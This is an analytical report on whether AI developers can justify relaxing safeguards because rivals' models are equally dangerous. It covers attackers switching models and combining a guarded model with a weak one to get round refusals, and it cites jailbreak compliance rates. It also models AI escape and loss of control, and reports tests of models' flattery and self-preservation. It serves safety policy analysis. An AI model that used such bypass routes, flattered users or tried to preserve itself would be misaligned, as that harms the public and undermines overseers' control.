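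Skilled users do switch quickly when a model refuses. When Hugging Face was investigating the July 2026 attack on its servers, leading American models declined to analyse the data because they couldn't tell a defender from an attacker. The company turned to GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, according to CNA's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent*. Hugging Face's business is hosting open models, though, so its experience is weak evidence of what a novice would do.

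OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) reports that in October 2025, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit the politician Sanae Takaichi, who later became Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later, the same user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without its help. The user also claimed that teams in their province had tried locally run Chinese models, including DeepSeek and Qwen, but OpenAI couldn't confirm this.

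The refusal evidently didn't stop the campaign, but that doesn't prove another model took ChatGPT's place. The user had already written a detailed outline, which the finished operation broadly followed, and the agency had plenty of staff. The campaign also achieved little. Most of the posts that OpenAI found got no engagement.

Other attackers go to considerable trouble to use guarded models. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes criminals who steal customers' access keys for Claude and resell them through brokers. One hacktivist ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys. A Russian-speaking criminal group tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model, and none worked. If a free, unguarded model were just as good, these people would have less reason to steal access to a guarded one. However, stolen keys also give criminals free computing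 power and make their activity look like somebody else's.

Some attackers may not know which model they are using. Sellers of the criminal toolkit Xanthorox advertised it as a private, self-hosted AI, but Google found that it ran on several commercial products, including Google's own Gemini, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Nation-State Hackers Embrace Gemini AI for Malicious Campaigns, Google Finds*. A buyer who thought they had switched to an independent model was still relying partly on one with safeguards. If Google relaxed those safeguards, that buyer would benefit without having to choose Gemini.

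All this suggests that m is well above zero. Anthropic banned 832 accounts for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, and WXXI News reports that people have used popular guarded chatbots to plan mass violence. But these figures come from the companies whose models were misused, and they leave out attackers who went straight to an open model. A developer also can't easily observe s, because it sees the refused request but not what the person does next.

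The evidence suggests that s varies with skill. Suppose that half of the 60 attackers who start with the guarded model are professionals who would all switch, and half are novices of whom only 60% would. The average s is still 80% and the added harm is still 1.08 attacks, but all of that harm comes from the twelve novices who would have stayed. If a developer assumed that everyone behaved like a state hacking team, it would estimate the added harm as zero.

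### Using two models together

The formula assumes that each attacker uses one model at a time. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024), in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, tested combining a capable model that refuses harmful requests with a weaker model that seldom does. The 300 tasks called for working code with a deliberate security flaw. Claude 3 Opus and the open-weight Llama 2 70B each succeeded about 3% of the time or less alone, and 43% of the time together.

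The gains from combining two models varied. For explicit images of people in unrealistic settings, the success rate was 30% with two models and no more than 2% with either one alone. For hacking scripts, the best pair succeeded 22% of the time, compared with 11% for the better of its two models alone. Mixtral, an open-weight model that refuses less often, produced flawed code 25% of the time by itself, and combining it with Claude 3 Opus raised this only to 31%.

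Jones and colleagues used GPT-4 to judge the code and scripts because experts would have cost too much, and they acknowledge this as a limitation. They labelled the images themselves, without knowing how each was made. The programming tasks were synthetic, and all the models are now old. Russinovich, Bullwinkel and colleagues found in *Divide, Consult, Conquer* (2026) that combining models still adds dangerous capability with 2026 models.

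Attackers also use several models in practice. *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (Axios, 2025) describes cases in which they typically planned with ChatGPT and carried out their schemes with other models. One Russian-based group used ChatGPT to write prompts that seemed to be for a separate video generator. These campaigns don't seem to have been very effective, but they show that attackers don't have to rely on a single developer.

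Williams and colleagues cite the 2024 experiment as a reason to doubt their third condition. If two models have different strengths, removing the second one's safeguards adds harm even when every attacker would otherwise have switched to the first. Suppose that all 100 attackers in the example would have used the lax model and 10 would have succeeded. The second developer then removes its safeguards, and half of the attackers use both models. If those attackers succeed 13% of the time, the expected total rises from 10 to 11.5.

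The experiment supports this only indirectly, because Jones and colleagues tested a frontier model with its safeguards on and didn't compare the risk from one unguarded frontier model with the risk from two. Their result could also support the opposing view. If attackers can already get useful work out of a guarded model by combining it with a weak one, its safeguards achieve less than the developer thinks, and removing them makes less difference. In the original example, raising q0 from 1% to 6% for this reason would reduce the added harm from 1.08 attacks to 0.48.

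### Catching attackers and helping defenders

Safeguards can also help when an attacker does switch to another model. Anthropic disclosed in September 2026 that people had used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* explains that the company could ban and report the accounts partly because Claude runs on systems it oversees. Nobody has comparable oversight of a model running on a private computer.

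An attacker who tries the guarded model first may therefore leave a trail before moving to the lax one. Suppose monitoring leads the authorities to 5% of the people who start with the guarded model, in time to stop them. Even if all 60 would have switched to the lax model and 6 would have succeeded, monitoring prevents 0.3 attacks on average. This benefit disappears if the developer stops monitoring, but not if it only loosens its filter. OpenAI learned of the Takaichi campaign because the user behind it came back to ChatGPT after the refusal.

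Relaxing safeguards may also prevent some harm, particularly in cybersecurity, where defenders need many of the same skills as attackers. In the original example, total risk would stay the same only if the newly unblocked defenders stopped 1.08 of the 10 successful attacks, or about one in nine. That is conceivable for software flaws, which defenders can find and repair before anyone exploits them, but seems much less likely for biological weapons.

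However, defenders can also switch to a laxer model, as Hugging Face did. If switching is so easy that the safeguards hardly hinder attackers, it should be almost as easy for defenders, who then gain little from the relaxation. OpenAI solved the problem by adding Hugging Face to its trusted access programme, which gives vetted users fuller capabilities and keeps the safeguards in place for everyone else.

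### Accidents

Switching between models matters much less for accidents, because the people harmed weren't looking for a dangerous model. A person who asks a chatbot about chest pain and gets bad advice didn't choose it for its weak safeguards. Williams and colleagues expect such harms, including bad health advice, "AI psychosis" and help with suicide, to grow with the number of people exposed to a risky model.

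To find the total risk, multiply each developer's number of users by the rate at which its model harms them, then add the results. Suppose a careless company has 10 million users and its model seriously harms 3 in every million each year. A careful company has 40 million users and a rate of 1 in a million. The first company's model harms 30 people a year and the second's harms 40, for a total of 70. If the careful company lowers its safeguards to its rival's level, its model harms 120 people a year instead of 40, and the total rises to 150.

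The increase of 80 people would be the same if the careless company didn't exist. The careless company makes the industry's total worse, but it doesn't reduce the benefit of the careful company's safeguards. Almost nobody switches, so s in the misuse formula is close to zero. A larger company also does more damage by relaxing its safeguards, even if its model is no more dangerous than anyone else's.

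Some cases are borderline. Someone determined to get information about suicide may try a second chatbot when the first refuses, which makes the case more like misuse. But many people in a crisis don't search methodically for the chatbot with the weakest safeguards, and a refusal that offers help may change what they do.

This problem affects companies' current clauses less than it might seem, because most frameworks deal with catastrophes and leave everyday harm to other policies. It would matter more if companies or regulators applied the same reasoning to ordinary product safety. Williams and colleagues suggest that structural harms, which arise as AI reshapes institutions and incentives, might also grow with each further deployment of a risky model. That is plausible, but such harms are harder to count, and nobody can attribute them to individual users.

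### Loss of control

A model could escape human control without an attacker choosing to use it, so each model that could escape is a separate source of danger. How much a second model adds to the total risk depends on how far its chance of escaping overlaps with the first's. Williams and colleagues say that if one model has a 1% chance of causing a loss-of-control event, two such models could double the probability.

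No. If the models' chances of escaping are independent, adding a second model with the same chance nearly doubles the total risk when that chance is small. If each of n models has a probability p of escaping, the probability that at least one does is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With p at 1%, this gives 1.99% for two models and 9.56% for ten.

If the chances are perfectly correlated, so that either every model escapes or none does, the probability of an escape stays at 1% no matter how many models there are. Reality is probably somewhere in between. In the middle column below, about half of each model's 1% comes from a flaw that all the models share, and the rest comes from separate causes.

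| Number of models | Independent chances | About half the risk shared | Fully shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00% | 1.00% | 1.00% |
| 2 | 1.99% | 1.50% | 1.00% |
| 3 | 2.97% | 1.99% | 1.00% |
| 10 | 9.56% | 5.39% | 1.00% |

The AI researcher David Krueger made a rougher version of this calculation in a post on LessWrong. There are three to ten frontier developers, depending on how one counts, so he estimated that the marginal risk from one of them should be only three to ten times smaller than the total. He didn't think a reduction of that size could turn an unacceptable chance of human extinction into an acceptable one. The independent column matches his estimate when the chances are small, since the third model adds 0.98 of the 2.97 percentage points, or about a third.

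A commenter replied with a counterexample in which the chances are large. Three developers each have an independent 80% chance of building an AI capable of killing everyone, and each has a 10% chance of having aligned it well enough by then that it won't. The first such AI settles the outcome, because a well-aligned one would prevent later misaligned ones. The chance that at least one developer builds such an AI is 1 − 0.2³, or 99.2%, and the first one has a 90% chance of killing everyone, so the total risk is 89.28%. With only two developers, the chance that at least one builds it is 96%, and the total risk is 86.4%.

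The third developer therefore adds 2.88 percentage points, far less than a third of the total. Most of the danger comes from the first developer, which alone creates a 72% risk. Krueger accepted that his analysis had been too naive, because a second cause adds nothing once a disaster has happened. He thought his estimate was more accurate when the risk is smaller.

His other correction, the main one, was that developers use similar technology. If the danger comes from uncertainty about whether that technology is safe at all, the developers' risks aren't independent, because if the first one fails, the rest probably will too. He added that more developers means more competition, which may lead all of them to take greater risks. The independence formula ignores that effect, so in this respect it may understate the risk another developer adds.

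The counterexample is about whether a third developer should exist, not whether a careful developer can relax its safeguards. Suppose one of the three has a 90% chance of aligning its AI and the other two still have a 10% chance each. If each is equally likely to be first, the probability of disaster is about 63%. If the careful developer then cuts its precautions until it is no safer than its rivals, the probability returns to 89%. A careful developer that lowers its standards therefore adds 26 percentage points to the probability of disaster, under nearly the same assumptions that make an extra reckless developer look unimportant.

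Different developers' chances of causing a disaster may be correlated. Stelling and colleagues found that developers' measures against loss of control "remain vastly underdeveloped", with most frameworks describing open research problems instead of working safeguards. If nobody knows how to make a highly capable model reliably safe, several developers could easily fail for the same reason. A second developer's model would then add less to the probability of disaster, though largely because its safeguards weren't achieving much.

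A marginal-risk clause lets a company relax its own precautions, and different companies' precautions are likely to fail independently even when their models have the same flaw. Suppose there is a 2% chance that all current models will try to escape. The first developer's containment would fail half the time and the second's one time in ten, so the probability of at least one escape is 1.1%. If the second developer lowers its containment to the level of the first, this rises to 1.5%. If the first developer had no containment at all, the probability would be 2% whether or not the second lowered its own.

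Those figures also leave out any extra harm from a second escape. Williams and colleagues suggest that several escaped models might reinforce each other's harmful behaviour or exchange code and strategies, which would make them harder to control. This is speculative, but if they are right, a model could increase the harm even if it didn't raise the chance that at least one model escapes.

### Where the claim holds best and worst

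The claim that total risk stays the same is most convincing for the theft of a model weaker than one anybody can download, because the thief gains almost nothing. Among misuse risks, it is most convincing for skilled attackers who have an equally capable open-weight model and can run it. Many cyberattackers fit that description better than people attempting biological weapons do, although cyberattackers also have the most experience using several models at once.

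The claim that total risk stays the same is weaker for novices, who are less likely to know which model to use or how to run it. OpenAI's High threshold for biology and chemistry and Anthropic's ASL-3 protections both concern this group. The claim may become more accurate for novices as open models improve and become easier to use, but a company that relied on it today would have to guess how many of them would switch models.

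The total risk of losing control of AI stays about the same only if the two developers' models would fail largely for the same reason and the rival's containment is so poor that the second developer's precautions hardly change the odds. A company could seldom establish both. The claim that total risk stays the same is weakest for accidents, because each company's safeguards protect its own users. A rival's carelessness gives a company no reason to expect that lowering its own safeguards would be harmless.

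## Can a developer know what a rival's model can do and how well it is guarded?

To estimate how much harm it would add by relaxing its safeguards, a developer needs to know how capable the rival's model is and how well its owner protects it. The developer has to find this out mostly from outside the rival company. Williams and colleagues say the developer must establish three things: that the rival's model has crossed a capability threshold, that its safeguards are weaker than the developer's own, and that lowering the developer's safeguards to match would not meaningfully raise total risk. They add that companies' frameworks don't explain how a company would establish any of these.

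The developer can get each one wrong in two directions, and only one direction leads to weaker safeguards.

| What the developer must find | Mistake that favours relaxing | Mistake that favours keeping safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| The rival's model has crossed the threshold | Overestimating what it can do | Underestimating what it can do |
| The rival's safeguards are weaker | Overlooking or underrating them | Overrating them |
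| Relaxing adds little risk | Overestimating how readily attackers would switch to the rival | Underestimating how readily they would switch |

Mistakes in the last column waste money and block legitimate users, while mistakes in the middle column remove a protection that was still preventing harm. All three findings have to be right, so a developer that is 80% sure of each, assuming the earlier ones are right, is only 51% sure of all three.

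Even an unbiased test can favour relaxing safeguards, because the developer needs only one careless rival to justify it and may have several to choose from. Suppose five rivals have models just below the threshold, and a test wrongly places each of them above it 10% of the time. If the errors are independent, there is a 41% chance that at least one rival appears to have crossed the threshold. Williams and colleagues also expect bias, since companies may overrate their own safeguards and underrate their competitors', and commercial pressure also favours relaxing.

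### What the rival's model can do

In May 2025, Anthropic couldn't tell whether its own model, Claude Opus 4, had crossed the threshold for ASL-3 protections, even though it had the weights, the people who had trained the model and all its internal test results. Its policy required these stricter protections unless the company had determined that a model was far enough below the threshold, so being unsure was reason enough to apply them.

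A competitor would have known less about Claude Opus 4 than Anthropic did. It might have taken the stricter protections as proof that the model was over the threshold, which Anthropic itself had not concluded. That mistake couldn't have justified relaxing the competitor's own safeguards, because Claude Opus 4 was well guarded, but wrongly believing that a poorly guarded model was over the threshold could.

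If a developer is unsure how dangerous its own model and a rival's are, caution requires it to treat its own as dangerous but to assume that the rival's is not dangerous enough to justify relaxing safeguards.

When OpenAI evaluates its own models, it tests versions that almost never refuse, with the best available supporting software. It still treats the results as a lower bound, because people may later find ways to get more out of the models. OpenAI can't test a rival's closed model this way, so if that model fails a dangerous task, OpenAI may not know whether it lacked the ability or had been trained to hold back. A model that holds back looks less capable than it is, so the error at least favours keeping safeguards.

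A developer that relies on a rival's own publicity tends to make the opposite error and overestimate the rival's model. Williams and colleagues warn that companies' public claims may be incomplete, exaggerated, or based on tests that aren't comparable. In 2026, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight Chinese model. The model was about as capable as American models released two months earlier on the benchmarks that DeepSeek reported, but closer to GPT-5, which was eight months old, on CAISI's benchmarks (CAISI, 2026).

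The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the same model's hacking skills in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026). It used 70 narrow tasks and several simulated networks, including one where a model must carry out a 32-step attack that AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours.

| Who tested DeepSeek V4 Pro | On what | Result | Age of the models it resembled |
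|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Benchmarks of its own choice | Similar to Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 | About 2 months |
| AISI | 70 narrow hacking tasks | Similar to Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| AISI | A simulated company network | Below Claude Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |
| CAISI | Nine benchmarks in five fields | Similar to GPT-5 | About 8 months |

The results differ partly because the tests measure different things. But a developer that trusted DeepSeek's figures could have concluded that an open-weight model matched its own newest model, while government testers at CAISI placed the open-weight model several months behind. CAISI had committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results, and it reproduced one of DeepSeek's reported scores to check that it was running the model properly.

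CAISI isn't neutral, however. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* says that the agency probably has a political agenda, and disputes its claim that the gap between American and Chinese models is widening, because an index by the firm Artificial Analysis shows a fairly steady gap. This objection applies more to the trend than to the result for V4 Pro. AISI, part of a different government, also found V4 Pro further behind than DeepSeek's figures implied, at least in hacking.

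Models with similar overall scores can also differ in the ability that matters. V4 Pro scored 90% on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 91%. On a set of difficult hacking challenges, CAISI scored Opus 4.6 at 46% and estimated V4 Pro's score at 32% from part of the set. Neither test measures whether a novice could make a biological weapon with the model's help, which is what the biology thresholds are about.

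### How well the rival guards it

Safeguards are harder to judge from outside than capabilities. Williams and colleagues note that companies may keep them secret for commercial or security reasons, and that two companies can reach the same level of protection by different methods. A tester who gets a chatbot to answer a dangerous question also can't see whether a monitoring system flagged the conversation and led the company to ban similar accounts. Such tests will therefore tend to underrate a closed rival's safeguards, which biases a developer towards relaxing its own.

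The developer also has to compare the rival's safeguards with its own. According to Williams and colleagues, companies appear to lack rigorous ways to measure how well even their own safeguards work. OpenAI promises to stay more protective than any rival it cites, but it could break that promise without knowing if it overrated its own filters.

Sometimes one model's safeguards are clearly much weaker than another's. In September 2025, CAISI reported that R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models it tested, complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8% for the American reference models. The US Commerce Secretary presented the evaluation as proof that American AI dominates, so its publishers had an interest in the result. However, others can repeat the test because R1-0528's weights are public.

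That result matters less than it seems to for a marginal-risk decision, because attackers can remove an open-weight model's refusals anyway. How well a model refuses matters much more for closed models, but an outside tester sees only part of their protection.

A developer may not learn everything about a rival's model even when its weights are open. A November 2026 joint report from the US House Homeland Security Committee found that Chinese models' behaviour and security can differ in ways that ordinary evaluations may not detect.

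Developers can learn more about closed models by cooperating. In early summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their in-house safety tests on the other's public models. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's tests of, among other things, how readily OpenAI's models flattered users, tried to preserve themselves or supported misuse. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reports that OpenAI's o3 behaved most robustly, while GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more often willing to help with misuse and gave detailed instructions for making drugs.

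Neither company could have based a marginal-risk decision on these results. VentureBeat reports that both had relaxed the protections outside the model itself, which a developer would need to know about to judge whose model was better guarded. The companies weren't attempting a like-for-like comparison, and they mostly tested how models tend to behave, which doesn't show whether a model has crossed a capability threshold in biology or hacking. The results were also soon out of date, because when OpenAI (2025) published its half on 27 August, it had already launched GPT-5, which it described as substantially improved in areas such as flattery and false statements.

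The exercise shows that rivals can give each other useful access. But OpenAI and Anthropic both had safety frameworks and agreed to take part. A company with weak safeguards has little reason to let a competitor document them, particularly if the competitor might then cite the findings to justify lowering its own safeguards.

### How much risk relaxing would add

A developer that has correctly established that a rival's model is dangerous and badly guarded must still decide which of its own safeguards it can reduce, and by how much, without meaningfully increasing total risk. That depends on whether attackers know about the rival's model, can easily switch to it, and gain nothing from using both, little of which the developer can observe.

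If the developer overestimates how readily attackers would switch to a rival's model, it won't discover the mistake quickly. If relaxing safeguards causes one extra successful attack every ten years on average, about nine years in ten will pass without one, and the developer could easily take those years as proof that its estimate was right. It would learn sooner from more common harms, such as minor cybercrime, but these involve different attackers and provide little evidence of how a would-be bioterrorist behaves.

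### Closed rivals and open-weight rivals

A finding about a closed model can go out of date, because the owner may well strengthen its filters or withdraw the model after a competitor announces that it is dangerous and unguarded. A developer that had relaxed its own safeguards would have to keep testing the rival's model and restore those safeguards as soon as the rival fixed the problem.

The availability of a closed rival's model can't justify releasing a model's weights, because the release is permanent and the rival's model may not be. If a developer released its weights because a closed rival was already offering the same capability without safeguards, and the rival then withdrew its model, the developer's own model would become the permanent source of the danger. A developer that only loosened a filter in response to the rival could tighten it again.

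A developer can assess an open-weight rival much more reliably than a closed one, because it can test the model as thoroughly as its own and outsiders can check the result. The baseline also can't become safer later, because the company that released the weights can't recall them, even if it comes to regret the release.

However, open-weight models rarely match those of a developer at the frontier. AISI found that GLM-5.2, the most capable open-weight model at hacking at the time of the tests, matched closed models from four months earlier on the narrow tasks and from nearly seven months earlier on the simulated network. The gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025. In December 2025, AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* put the gap in all-round ability at four to eight months, based on other organisations' data.

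In the months before an open-weight model catches up with a new frontier model, the only comparable models are other developers' closed models, which the frontier developer can't examine properly. If it waits until an open-weight model has caught up, it can make the comparison with far better evidence. If a developer is some way behind the frontier, an open-weight model may already be more capable than its own, in which case it doesn't have to wait.

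The length of the gap is uncertain. AISI's network results come from fewer tests than its results on narrow tasks. AISI also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so it probably underestimates them slightly. It warns that open models may not repeat the unusually large jumps in hacking ability that it saw in two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, in April 2026. The study covers only hacking, so a developer couldn't use it to judge whether open models have caught up in biology.

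Price is another reason that similar scores may not mean similar danger. At advertised prices, one full attempt at the simulated networks cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, so an attacker could make about seventy attempts with the weaker model for the price of one with the stronger. A developer that compared only success rates per attempt would underrate the rival's model, which would make it more inclined to keep its own safeguards.

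### OpenAI's gpt-oss release

In August 2025, OpenAI released the weights of two gpt-oss models and published a comparison with existing models to support the decision. This was the same kind of reasoning as in its marginal-risk clause, though OpenAI wasn't using the clause, which concerns models that have crossed the High or Critical threshold. The case tests that reasoning under favourable conditions, because OpenAI could run the rival open-weight models itself.

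Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, asked how dangerous the larger gpt-oss model could become in the hands of a skilled, well-funded attacker. They tested the ordinary model and versions they had altered to be as capable as possible at biology or hacking. Because OpenAI would have no meaningful way to intervene after release, they gave more weight than in earlier releases to what the model would add to existing technology.

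#### Biology

For biology, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with three open-weight models from Chinese developers: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. They also included a version of OpenAI's closed model o3 that didn't refuse requests. Their four main tests covered practical laboratory knowledge, mistakes in written protocols, the stages of creating a biological threat, and problems in experiments that specialists had carried out. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, helped run four more. The table gives the results for the version of gpt-oss that OpenAI altered.

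| Test | Compared with open-weight models | Compared with o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Practical laboratory knowledge | Similar to Kimi K2 | One point better |
| Mistakes in written protocols | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1-0528 | Worse |
| Stages of creating a biological threat | No clear difference from any of the three | Worse |
| Problems in specialists' own experiments | Clearly better than the competitors | Worse |
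| SecureBio's four tests, on average | About 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with web access | Similar |

Without alterations or web access, gpt-oss had a smaller lead. On most of the tests, at least one existing open-weight model scored as well or nearly as well. Even the altered version did worse than human experts at finding mistakes in protocols. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might slightly increase biological capability but wouldn't significantly advance the frontier.

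gpt-oss had its clearest lead over other open-weight models on the test based on specialists' own experiments. The specialists, all with doctorates, had written down procedures that nobody could find online, so the models are unlikely to have memorised the answers. This suggests that gpt-oss added something beyond what other open-weight models offered, though one test of 52 procedures can't show how much it would help an attacker.

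Wallace and colleagues didn't alter the rival models the way they altered gpt-oss, so they underestimated what an attacker could get out of those models. This probably exaggerates gpt-oss's lead, so the error is on the side of caution. They acknowledge a margin of error of several percentage points on some tests, which is too large to detect the difference between 9% and 10% in the earlier invented example.

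#### Hacking

Wallace and colleagues tested hacking with competition challenges and five simulated networks. They compared gpt-oss only with o3, because OpenAI had judged even its most capable released models well below the High threshold in this field. No version of gpt-oss did better than o3. None of the models, including o3, completed any of the networks without hints.

The results therefore indicate that gpt-oss was not especially dangerous in absolute terms, but they don't show how much it added to what hackers could already do with other open-weight models. Tests that CAISI published in December 2025 partly fill this gap. On Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, gpt-oss scored 49.5% and DeepSeek R1-0528 scored 35.5%. On CVE-Bench, which uses known software flaws, they scored 42.2% and 36%. gpt-oss may well have raised the level of hacking ability available in a model that anyone could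 download.

#### How much the comparison decided

Wallace and colleagues say that their findings "contributed to our decision" to release gpt-oss. They didn't set out to make a final judgment of its risk, which under OpenAI's framework also depends on the likely threats and the available safeguards. They judged the added risk to be small because of the model's absolute abilities and how it compared with other open-weight models, and they caution that open-weight developers should consider both. For hacking, their case rests almost entirely on absolute ability, since the paper doesn't compare gpt-oss with any other developer's model on that skill.

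The comparison with o3 served as evidence about both the absolute risk of gpt-oss and what gpt-oss would add to the world. OpenAI had already placed o3 below its High threshold, so a model that scored lower was probably below it too, provided OpenAI had judged o3 correctly. The comparison is weaker evidence about what gpt-oss would add, because the public could use o3 only with its safeguards on and OpenAI could withdraw it at any time.

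For biology, Wallace and colleagues defend using a version of o3 that never refuses as an upper bound on what attackers could get by bypassing o3's safeguards. But the more an assessor assumes attackers can already do, the less a new model appears to add, so using an upper bound as the baseline favours release. The comparison with models anyone could already download doesn't have this weakness.

The paper also bases a model's added risk only on its test scores, though its limitations section acknowledges that other factors could matter, such as how easy a model is to run. Popularity could matter too. CAISI's figures imply that people downloaded gpt-oss in its first month more than twice as often as DeepSeek R1 and more than twenty times as often as the later Kimi K2 Thinking. Downloads are a poor measure of misuse, but a well-known model from a famous company may reach people who would never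 have found an equally capable alternative.

SecureBio's involvement gave the biology results some outside scrutiny. But OpenAI, which wanted to release the model, designed the comparison, did most of the testing and drew the conclusions. The paper partly offsets this by reporting results that don't favour the release, including gpt-oss's clear lead on one of the tests.

### Kimi K3

A defence like OpenAI's would have been harder to make a year later for Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Moonshot opened the model to users on 16 July 2026 and planned to release the weights by 27 July. Between those dates, UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested the model's hacking abilities and published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

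How much risk Kimi K3 added depended on the baseline, because it was considerably better at hacking than the models people could already download but well behind the most capable closed models. On tests of how far a model can get in turning a known software flaw into a working attack, it scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, the leading open-weight model at hacking in June. On the simulated company network, it reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the most capable American models.

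The comparison with GLM-5.2 is more relevant to an attacker, because UK AISI and CAISI had turned off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, while the public can use those models only with the safeguards on. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting to develop attacks. In one of ten attempts, it completed the whole attack on a simulated network with no active defenders, so the testers concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended business systems if someone gave it initial access.

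The institutes called their findings preliminary. They could run only some of their tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model, and they estimated its overall hacking ability from a single benchmark of 41 tasks. Outsiders can test a model like this much more thoroughly once its weights are public, but by then its developer can no longer use the results to decide whether to release it.

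## Do competitor baselines wear safety standards down?

Even if a developer could measure its rivals perfectly, comparing itself with them might still lower safety standards across the industry. Williams and colleagues describe two ways this could happen. One is a "race to the bottom", in which one careless developer suddenly gives all the others a reason to weaken their safeguards. The other is a "boiling frog" dynamic, in which many companies each add a little risk until the total becomes large without anyone noticing. The Frontier Model Forum calls this slower process "risk creep", and a rule that prevents a sudden drop in standards may do little to prevent it.

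### A sudden drop

Suppose developer A's safeguards stop 90 of every 100 dangerous requests and developer B's stop 80. A new company then releases an equally capable model whose safeguards stop 30. If A and B both have a rule like OpenAI's, which requires them to stay more protective than the rival they cite, each may drop to 31.

Suppose 100 people make a dangerous request to each of the three models, and nobody switches between them. Before A and B relax their safeguards, 100 of the requests get through, and afterwards 208 do. The newcomer accounts for only 70 of the 208, but its arrival gave A and B their reason to relax. Williams and colleagues say that this kind of comparison lets the least responsible company set the baseline for the industry.

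OpenAI's clause also requires that an adjustment not meaningfully increase overall risk. That should rule out such a large drop, but whether it does depends on what the company assumes about attackers. If A and B believed that everyone they refused would get the same help from the newcomer, they would conclude that their own safeguards achieved nothing.

The floor does stop A and B from taking turns citing each other to lower their safeguards. A could cite B and drop from 90 to 81, but B couldn't then cite A, because A's safeguards would still be stronger. Among the developers that follow the rule, the one with the weakest safeguards can only cite a company that doesn't follow it. The group's safeguards therefore never fall below the weakest ones outside it.

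Anthropic's wording from October 2024 to February 2026 had no such floor, at least in the clause that Williams and colleagues reproduce. The Frontier Model Forum attributes to Anthropic a promise to keep "more conservative safeguards than the other AI developer", but those words don't appear in the clause. Without a floor, A could respond to the newcomer by dropping to 20, and B could then cite A and drop to 10. Anthropic's premise that it would add only a small amount of risk might have stopped it from going that far.

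A floor also fails if developers misjudge each other. Commercial pressure could easily lead developers A and B to underestimate each other's protection level by, say, 20 points.

| Step | What the developer believes | A's actual level | B's actual level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 90 | 80 |
| A relaxes | B is at 60 | 61 | 80 |
| B relaxes | A is at 41 | 61 | 42 |
| A relaxes again | B is at 22 | 23 | 42 |
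| B relaxes again | A is at 3 | 23 | 4 |

Each developer sincerely believes at every step that it is the more careful one, and no newcomer is needed. OpenAI's requirements to rigorously confirm the facts and to share information are meant to prevent such mistakes. For example, B could publicly correct A after the first step if it was willing to reveal how its safeguards work.

The floor is much weaker if the careless rival has released an open-weight model, because users can remove that model's safeguards. The model's protection level is then close to zero, so a developer can drop nearly all of its own safeguards and still stay just above it. Only the condition on overall risk then restrains the developer.

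A developer might also relax its safeguards because it expects a rival to do so. According to *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), if companies count the systems they expect from competitors, each may behave recklessly partly because it thinks the others will. In the example, A and B could both lower their safeguards without any newcomer, and each could then cite the other's change as proof that its forecast was right. Anthropic's 2024 clause was open to this problem because a rival only had to be "on track" to pass a threshold, whereas OpenAI has to confirm that the rival has already acted.

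### What race models add

Economists and AI researchers have studied similar pressures with formal models. The best known is in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. In their model, several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a level of skill and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus safety wins. The winner's level of safety is the probability that its AI causes no disaster.

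How hard the teams race depends on their "enmity". A team scores 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 minus its enmity if a rival wins safely. At an enmity of 1, a rival's safe win is as bad for a team as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's skill, and the leader is ahead by 0.2. If the leader is very careful, the other team can overtake it by being less careful. The leader prevents this by cutting its own safety until overtaking is no longer worth the risk:

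leader's safety = lead ÷ enmity

With an enmity of 1, the leader's safety is 0.2, so the chance of disaster is 80%. With an enmity of 0.5, its safety is 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60%. If enmity is 0.2 or lower, the leader can be completely safe. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that additional teams can make the race more dangerous, especially when cutting corners matters more than skill. They were surprised to find that the danger grows as teams learn more about each other's skill.

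Later models give more mixed results. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) found that teams may stop racing if they discover they are far apart, but may cut more corners if they discover they are close. *To Regulate or Not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) modelled a population of developers that copy whichever strategy is most successful. It found that private and public interests conflict only under some conditions. For instance, caution can prevail without regulation if carelessness is dangerous enough to the careless developer itself.

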